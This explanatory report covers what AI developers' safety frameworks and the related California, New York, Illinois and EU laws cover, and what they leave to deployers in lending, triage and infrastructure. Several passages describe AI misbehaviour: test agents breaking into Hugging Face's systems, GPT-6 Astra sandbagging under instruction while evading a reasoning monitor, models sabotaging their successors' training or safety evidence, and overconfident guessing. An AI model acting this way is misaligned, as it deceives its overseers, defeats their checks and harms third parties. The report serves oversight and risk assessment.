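# What AI developers' safety frameworks cover, and what they leave to others, in high-stakes business processes

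## What is a developer safety framework?

Suppose a lender wants to use a general-purpose AI model, one that can also write software and answer medical questions, to help decide who gets a loan. The model reads an applicant's payslips and bank statements, works out income and regular outgoings, and writes a short recommendation. Other software combines the recommendation with a credit score and the lender's cut-offs. Some applications also go through human review, in which a loan officer checks the model's output before it takes effect.

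Such a decision usually involves several organisations. The developer trained and released the model. An integrator built a loan-processing product on the model and sold it to lenders. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work. A large bank may build on the model directly, without an integrator. Statutes use these terms differently. In the American state laws described below, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others, as a developer does at release. European law calls the developer a "provider".

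The model is only one part of the lender's system, which also includes the applicants' data, the surrounding software, the staff and the lending rules. Model-level safety concerns how the model behaves, independent of any particular use. System-level safety depends on whether the whole process keeps harm acceptably low. A model that reliably refuses to help make a nerve agent may still misread a payslip. Even if it reads every payslip correctly, the lender may have set a bad cut-off for approving loans.

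### What a framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, such a document is meant to outline the company's risk management practices and justify the view that these keep risk acceptable. Companies publish frameworks under names such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework", where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models.

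Most frameworks centre on a promise that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company will have extra safeguards in place before release. The company sets this level, called a capability threshold, in advance. It derives the threshold from a threat model, which is a plausible path from something the model can do to a catastrophe. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, such as filtering the model's answers, limiting who has access, or monitoring use. To find out whether the model reaches the threshold, the company runs tests that have to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak attempt would understate the danger. Some risk will remain even with safeguards. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should state how much of this residual risk the company will accept, and show why the safeguards keep it below that limit.

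For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk. At the "Critical" level, which includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards must already be working during development. OpenAI has considerable discretion in deciding what counts as "meaningful" help and "sufficiently" minimized risk.

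Not every framework has all of these parts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds. Nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. The most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

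The framework sets out the developer's general rules. When the developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran on that model and their results, usually along with the threat models behind the tests and the safeguards it applied. A lender that wants to know what the developer tested before release will find more in the system card than in the framework.

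### How the frameworks arose

METR introduced the idea in 2023. That September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first company to publish a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

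Other companies followed, partly under diplomatic pressure. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

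These frameworks were voluntary, and developers could rewrite them. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. It also turned several of its former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They pointed out that the promise had always been conditional, because earlier versions contained an escape clause, and that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They also valued a new commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses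 overall risk and explains the company's decisions to proceed. They still worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in exchange.

The reasons may be good, but the change matters to anyone who relies on the framework. A lender that had cited the pause commitment in its risk assessment in January 2026 would have had to remove it by March.

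### How a voluntary document gained legal force

California was the first state to make the practice mandatory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) passed in September 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the main duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally.

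Developers, not the state, choose the thresholds. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes a design in which the state trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to check what the companies claim. A large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. How much this binds a developer depends on how it worded the framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A developer may also lawfully loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

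SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers commonly set out these restrictions in a usage policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with a model. The intended uses and restrictions may be the most useful part of the report for the lender, since they can show whether the developer meant the model to be used for credit decisions.

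SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. If a lender used a frontier model and wrongly turned down thousands of applicants, the harm would not meet this definition. The lender would also have no duties under SB 53, which fall on companies that train frontier models, because it has only bought access to one.

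New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows the same plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), most of the changes bring it into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's bill text still differs from that law in some ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. That office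 can write further rules.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to have a framework and an audit begin only on 1 January 2028.

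The European Union's AI Act also imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, but those that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code is more prescriptive about thresholds than the American statutes. As METR quotes it, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, based on model capabilities, for each systemic risk they identify. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached.

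| Law | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General, through a civil action |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not yet in force; takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State Attorney General, through a civil action |
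| EU AI Act, with the code of practice as a route to compliance | In force; fines for developers of general-purpose models possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Developers have responded by writing additional documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. A deployer should therefore check which document it is reading, because the promises a state can enforce may be in the compliance document rather than the better-known policy.

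State action against developers extends beyond these frameworks. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations into hacks by its AI agents. Johnson does not link the claims to SB 53. The alleged failures concern how the developer ran its own tests rather than how customers used a finished model.

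### Assurance and who provides it

A lender that has a model's system card still has to decide how much to rely on it. It needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a stated claim about safety is true. The claim has to be specific, because evidence can hardly support or undermine one as broad as "this model is safe". Evidence can support or undermine the claim that "this model gives a novice no meaningful help with a known biological weapon", but that evidence does almost nothing to support a different claim, such as "this loan process rarely refuses applicants who would have repaid". Stelling and colleagues use "assurance" more narrowly, for evidence of safety that a developer must offer when its security measures and limits on use are no longer enough. Their example is a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system's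 risk is acceptable. An assurance case is the same kind of argument, made for a stated use.

Frameworks rest mostly on self-assessment by the party that built or sells the system, rather than on independent assessment by a party with no stake in the result. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, decides whether the model has passed and writes the system card. Williams and Freund point out that under Anthropic's revised policy, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments, but independent reviewers examine the Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. California and New York ask large developers to describe their use of outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors took part, but set no minimum. Even the Illinois audit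 will examine whether a developer complies with the act, not whether a lender's process treats applicants properly.

Self-assessment can still be honest and well informed, and the developer often knows its model better than any outsider could. But the same caution applies to self-assessments further down the chain, such as an integrator's accuracy figures for its own loan product or a lender's report on a process its own staff designed.

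### Credit, triage and infrastructure

The lender's loan decisions are a high-stakes process, meaning a business process whose errors can seriously harm people's health, money, rights or essential services. In credit, the harm tends to be spread across many people. A wrong refusal may cause one family to lose a house, and a fault that affects one group of applicants may go unnoticed for months because each refusal letter looks reasonable by itself. The lender usually has time to correct a single case if someone notices the error.

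Clinical triage leaves less time to catch a mistake. A hospital sorts arriving patients by urgency, and a model might suggest a priority based on each patient's vital signs and a nurse's notes. If it ranks a patient with an early heart attack too low, that patient waits, perhaps while staff treat people who are less ill. The hospital is the deployer, and it may have bought the tool from an integrator as one feature of a larger records system.

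In infrastructure control, the deployer is a company such as a grid operator or a water utility. A model might forecast demand, sort alarms or recommend which lines to switch. In a more automated plant, it might control the equipment directly. One wrong instruction can cut off thousands of households at once, and the control room may have minutes or less to reverse it.

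## Which risks do the frameworks cover?

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. None has a risk category for a wrongly refused loan, a badly ranked patient or a mistaken switching instruction. The companies wrote these documents to address catastrophic risks, and they disagree about how severe harm must be to count as catastrophic.

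### How severe the harm must be

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It addresses many lesser harms through other safety work.

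OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document of May 2026, covers much smaller harms. It applies to foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from the company's most advanced models, including the risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage or losses. That dollar figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the older document. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

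Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) addresses the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic intends the plain meaning of those words, not any statutory definition, and sets no numerical threshold for such harms.

If someone used a model to plan an attack that killed 200 people, the death toll would meet the figure in OpenAI's compliance document but fall short of the definition in its Preparedness Framework, and probably of Anthropic's definition too.

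### Categories and thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them using five criteria, including that the harm must be measurable and new. Each category has a "High" threshold, for abilities that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, for abilities that open a new kind of route.

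In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets given only a broad goal.

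OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds are based on how much a model speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months.

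Each risk category has its own requirements, which apply when a model crosses a threshold. Some requirements concern misuse by people, and others concern misaligned models, which act against the intentions of their developer or user.

| Category | Required at High | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
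| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

OpenAI also keeps a list of abilities that it studies but does not yet track in this way. They include abilities related to nuclear and radiological weapons, working for long periods without human direction, and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through rules on model behaviour and product use.

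Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes three tiers of rising capability for the first three risks, but none yet for manipulation. It argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of a few hundred specialists, and so develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026)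 says in its version history that it revised this higher threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely.

Another threshold covers automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The remaining threshold concerns misaligned AI. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which have their own category at OpenAI.

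Anthropic lists its responses to each threshold in two columns. One column covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. For known weapons, it plans to keep or improve its current protections, which include classifiers that screen requests and answers, controls on who may bypass the classifiers, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. The other column covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Under this higher standard, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it. A deployer who quotes the policy should check which column the quotation comes from.

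Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no extra protections. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets these levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also includes a more tentative approach to models that might learn to undermine human control.

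### Misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings"

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" will not apply to a bank's or hospital's work in most cases, because Anthropic uses the phrase to mean something much narrower than a high-stakes process.

The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. It must also be plausible that such a system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic includes inadvertent sabotage. But a triage model that ranks heart attacks too low falls far short of the threshold, however many patients it harms.

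Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies. A model that writes much of a developer's code could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic writes that the threshold may later apply to systems used in government and "other high-stakes settings". These could plausibly include a national grid operator, but Anthropic doesn't name any industry or give a date in the policy.

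For now, Anthropic commits to using its Risk Reports to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It recommends that the industry present an argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage of this kind. While models remain weak, developers can base this argument mostly on what the models cannot do. As models improve, developers will need other support for it, such as restrictions on what models can access inside the company, review of the code they write, and evidence that they do not tend to deceive people. A deployer that gives a model broad access to its systems could adopt these measures too, although Anthropic does not ask deployers to do so in its policy.

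### One release, step by step

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful test of the Preparedness Framework because it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in any category.

The procedure begins with a threat model for each category, which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies two routes to severe harm in cybersecurity. An attacker could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised action without a malicious user. In biology, the company's working theory is that novices mostly lack practical laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

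OpenAI then runs automated capability tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI tries to test what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it uses the strongest settings and, where possible, a version that rarely refuses. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more thorough testing, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model.

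OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High threshold in biology. Because Astra refused many of the questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
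| Knowledge that usually comes only from hands-on work | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI then compared the scores with the thresholds and counted three of the four as passed, although the score on the hands-on knowledge test meets its threshold only if refusals count as correct answers. It suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it still treated Astra as High, and noted that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

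To assess whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new. Astra fell short on all four. In one, it predicted how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would package their genetic material, and scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI found it difficult to set thresholds for the three new tests, and relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The assessment therefore depended on human judgment about where to set the thresholds and how much weight to give each test.

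The evidence was clearer in cybersecurity, where OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI judged the model to be below High in self-improvement.

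After a High or Critical result, OpenAI has to identify specific safeguards for each route to harm and a way of checking that they work. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a test using attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts that seem risky, and at first it let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber abilities. To guard against the model itself, OpenAI added automated monitoring that checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and that can stop a task.

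OpenAI warned that this monitoring might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company reaches the model through its own software, the task stops. A company that has built Astra into a process therefore needs a plan for jobs that stop partway through.

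The framework then requires OpenAI to produce a Safeguards Report that maps each route to harm to the measures against it, describes how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI discloses some of the remaining uncertainty in the system card. When it told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming.

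This finding matters most for the tests that Astra failed. OpenAI already rates Astra's hacking ability at the highest level, so concealment is not a concern there. But a model that was holding back would also score low on the Critical biology tests. There is no evidence that Astra held back on them. It hid its ability when told to, and in other tests it respected security limits better than its predecessor. Still, anyone who relies on the low scores also relies on those other tests.

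In the last step, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released the model two days later.

That conclusion covers severe harm in the tracked categories. The system card also reports on other matters, including conversations about self-harm, protections for teenagers and attempts to hijack the model through hidden instructions. A deployer may find those results more relevant to its work, but they do not determine the capability level OpenAI assigns under the framework.

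### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

OpenAI reached the Critical level before it had published a framework for dealing with it. When OpenAI wrote version 2 in April 2025, it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in.

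OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards in training and release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this change more strongly, as a rewrite.

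Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, published in 2025, still appears to be current as of early December 2026. The Astra system card applies the same Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes protections during research, internal use and external release, but it does not seem to replace version 2.

The Preparedness Framework does not contain the standard it calls for. OpenAI did slow down, restarting its largest training run only on 28 August, after it had introduced new security requirements. It also described its safeguards in some detail, and arguably specified the standard by doing so, but a customer has to piece that standard together from announcements and the system card. A bank that cites the framework as evidence about Astra should also cite those documents, with their dates.

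### Who decides, and what counts as acceptable

At OpenAI, leadership makes the final decision and a board committee oversees it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) approve each Risk Report and decide whether its assessment is good enough to support the company's plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose directors. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report cannot block a release.

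The companies also use different tests for the risk that remains. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which in principle allows it to proceed with a large risk if the expected benefit is larger.

Both companies can take their rivals into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models have already created. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.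 In either case, another company's actions could change the protections around a model that a deployer uses.

Google DeepMind deems a model's risk "acceptable" if testing shows that the model has reached none of the critical capability levels. If the model has reached one, Google prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release.

"Acceptable" here describes how a model compares with Google's own list of critical capability levels. Google can use the word without having estimated the chance of every kind of harm and found it small. A model could misread one payslip in ten and still present an acceptable risk in this sense, because no critical capability level covers payslip reading. A lender should not copy the word from a Google document into its own risk register, where "acceptable" should mean that someone has compared the likely losses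 to the lender and its applicants with a limit the lender chose.

### Frameworks closer to business use

Other large developers mostly follow the same pattern. Meta's framework of February 2025 focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that would make them possible. It would withhold a model that gave significant help towards such an outcome, and would stop development if the model uniquely enabled one and no safeguard could prevent it. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its own criteria for choosing risks.

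Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the same month, and both cover weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft's also covers advanced autonomy, and Amazon's also covers the automation of AI research. Both companies promise safeguards before they release a model whose capabilities reach a dangerous level. A hospital or lender choosing between these companies would find little difference in what their frameworks cover.

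Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks differ widely from this pattern. METR cautions that each company's policy takes its own approach to managing risk.

Cohere sells language models mainly to businesses, and its 2025 framework starts from how those customers are likely to use them. It covers malicious use, such as writing malware, and also unintended harm from ordinary use, such as output that leads to unlawful discrimination or code with security flaws. Cohere judges how likely and how severe these harms are in a business setting. It is sceptical of building a framework around abilities that could be catastrophic but whose link to real harm is still uncertain.

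Of the frameworks described here, Cohere's comes closest to covering the lender's problem. If a model summarised the finances of applicants from one ethnic group less favourably than those of other applicants, the result would count as a risk to manage under Cohere's framework. However, the framework cannot show whether a particular lender's whole process discriminates.

NVIDIA's framework, also from 2025, includes intended use in its risk rating. It scores a model on what it can do, where people will use it and how much it can do without supervision. A higher score calls for closer assessment and stronger controls. The same ability can therefore lead to different ratings in different settings, whereas under OpenAI's thresholds a model's capability level is the same whether it drafts advertisements or sorts alarms in a power station. NVIDIA also lists large-scale unlawful discrimination among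 its risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But it bases its rating on the use it expects, and a grid operator that later connects the model to live switching equipment changes both where the model is used and how much it can do without supervision.

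## Which harms do the frameworks leave out?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out wrongly refused loans because of how OpenAI chooses which risks to cover. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Most harms from ordinary business use fail at least two of these five criteria.

### A loan refusal against the five criteria

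Suppose a lender's model overlooks an applicant's second income. The recommendation comes out too pessimistic, and the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.

**Plausible** means that OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from a frontier model to a severe harm. The path from the overlooked income to the refusal is easy to trace, although the refusal falls far short of what OpenAI calls severe.

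The risk must be **measurable**, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for harm. A lender can measure how often a model misreads payslips by comparing its figures with figures that staff have checked by hand. It is harder to measure how often the final decision is wrong, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. A payslip test also differs from the tests OpenAI has in mind, which look for abilities that make a model more dangerous as they grow. A misread payslip comes from a lack of ability, so a better score would usually mean less danger.

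**Severe.** The loan refusal clearly fails here, because OpenAI counts only mass casualties or enormous economic damage as severe.

To be **net new**, an outcome must be impossible to bring about at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of "threat actor" using the tools of about 2021. Lenders were refusing creditworthy people long before then, often with automated credit scores. A language model might let a small lender make such mistakes more cheaply, but counting that as net new would stretch a criterion designed around attackers.

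A harm is **instantaneous or irremediable** if people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to put it right. A family that loses a house because of a refusal feels the loss immediately and may never get that house back, so a single case arguably meets this criterion. But a pattern of wrong refusals builds up over months, and the lender can reopen cases and pay compensation.

The "net new" criterion can exclude large harms as well as small ones. If a hospital used a model that ranked thousands of patients wrongly, OpenAI could still argue that the harm was not net new, because nurses and older software made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's categories would also leave out a city blackout caused by a grid operator's own model recommending the wrong switch, although the cybersecurity category covers a model that helps an attacker cause the same blackout.

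OpenAI's more recent documents divide the dangers in much the same way. *Managing frontier AI risk* groups OpenAI's protections for released models under misuse and misalignment. A misread payslip may fall under neither, because it involves no malicious user and the model may have been trying to do what the lender wanted.

### A billion dollars a year without an incident

Small harms can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lender handles 500,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 10,000 people. If each wrong refusal costs the applicant $5,000, perhaps through a more expensive loan elsewhere or a lost deposit, the total is $50 million a year. If twenty lenders of this size use the same model and make mistakes at the same rate, they wrongly refuse 200,000 people a year, at a total cost of $1 billion.

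OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also uses the figure of a billion dollars, but for losses "arising from a single incident". In the example, each refusal is a separate incident and costs $5,000. A lawyer might argue that a faulty update behind all the refusals was itself a single incident, but the harm would still not fit any of the framework's four risk categories. The Preparedness Framework's figure is much higher. It would take 2,000 such lenders to reach even $100 billion in a year.

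The example counts every wrong refusal, including those the lender would have made without the model. If loan officers working alone had wrongly refused 3% of applicants, the model would have spared 5,000 people at each lender a wrong refusal and saved them $25 million. A developer that looked only at added risk would correctly count this as an improvement. But if the officers' rate had been 1%, the model would have doubled the harm. The lender can't tell which is true until it has measured both rates, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to measure them.

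### What no threshold catches

Ordinary error does not trigger a capability threshold, however common it is. Neither does bias, which a lender can miss if it checks only its overall error rate and does not compare groups. In the example, suppose one applicant in ten belongs to a particular ethnic group, and the lender wrongly refuses 11% of that group and 1% of everyone else. That makes 5,500 wrong refusals among 50,000 people and 4,500 among the other 450,000. The total is still 10,000, or 2% overall.

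Another problem is overconfident guessing. If a model can't read a payslip and fills in a believable income instead of leaving the field blank, the loan officer may have no reason to check the document. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The rate is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it fails to answer correctly.

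In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Google's models did much better, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures are the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all its answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, it guesses wrongly on about 18 of the remaining 30 and declines to answer 12. With a rate of 4%, it guesses wrongly on about one and declines 29. A model that got 98 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other two would have a rate of 100% with only two mistakes. A lender therefore needs to know both how often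 a model is right and what it does when it isn't. It also needs to test both on its own documents, since reading a bank statement is a different task from recalling a fact. The differences between the leading models are still large enough to matter when choosing one, and OpenAI's capability thresholds do not depend on them.

Updates can also change how a model behaves in a lender's process. OpenAI applies its framework to a new release or update if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. Examples include letting customers train the model further, or an incremental update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The framework would not apply to an update that made the model slightly worse at reading handwritten payslips. If that update raised the lender's rate of wrong refusals from 2% to 4%, and the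 lender took three months to notice, about 2,500 more people would have been wrongly refused a loan.

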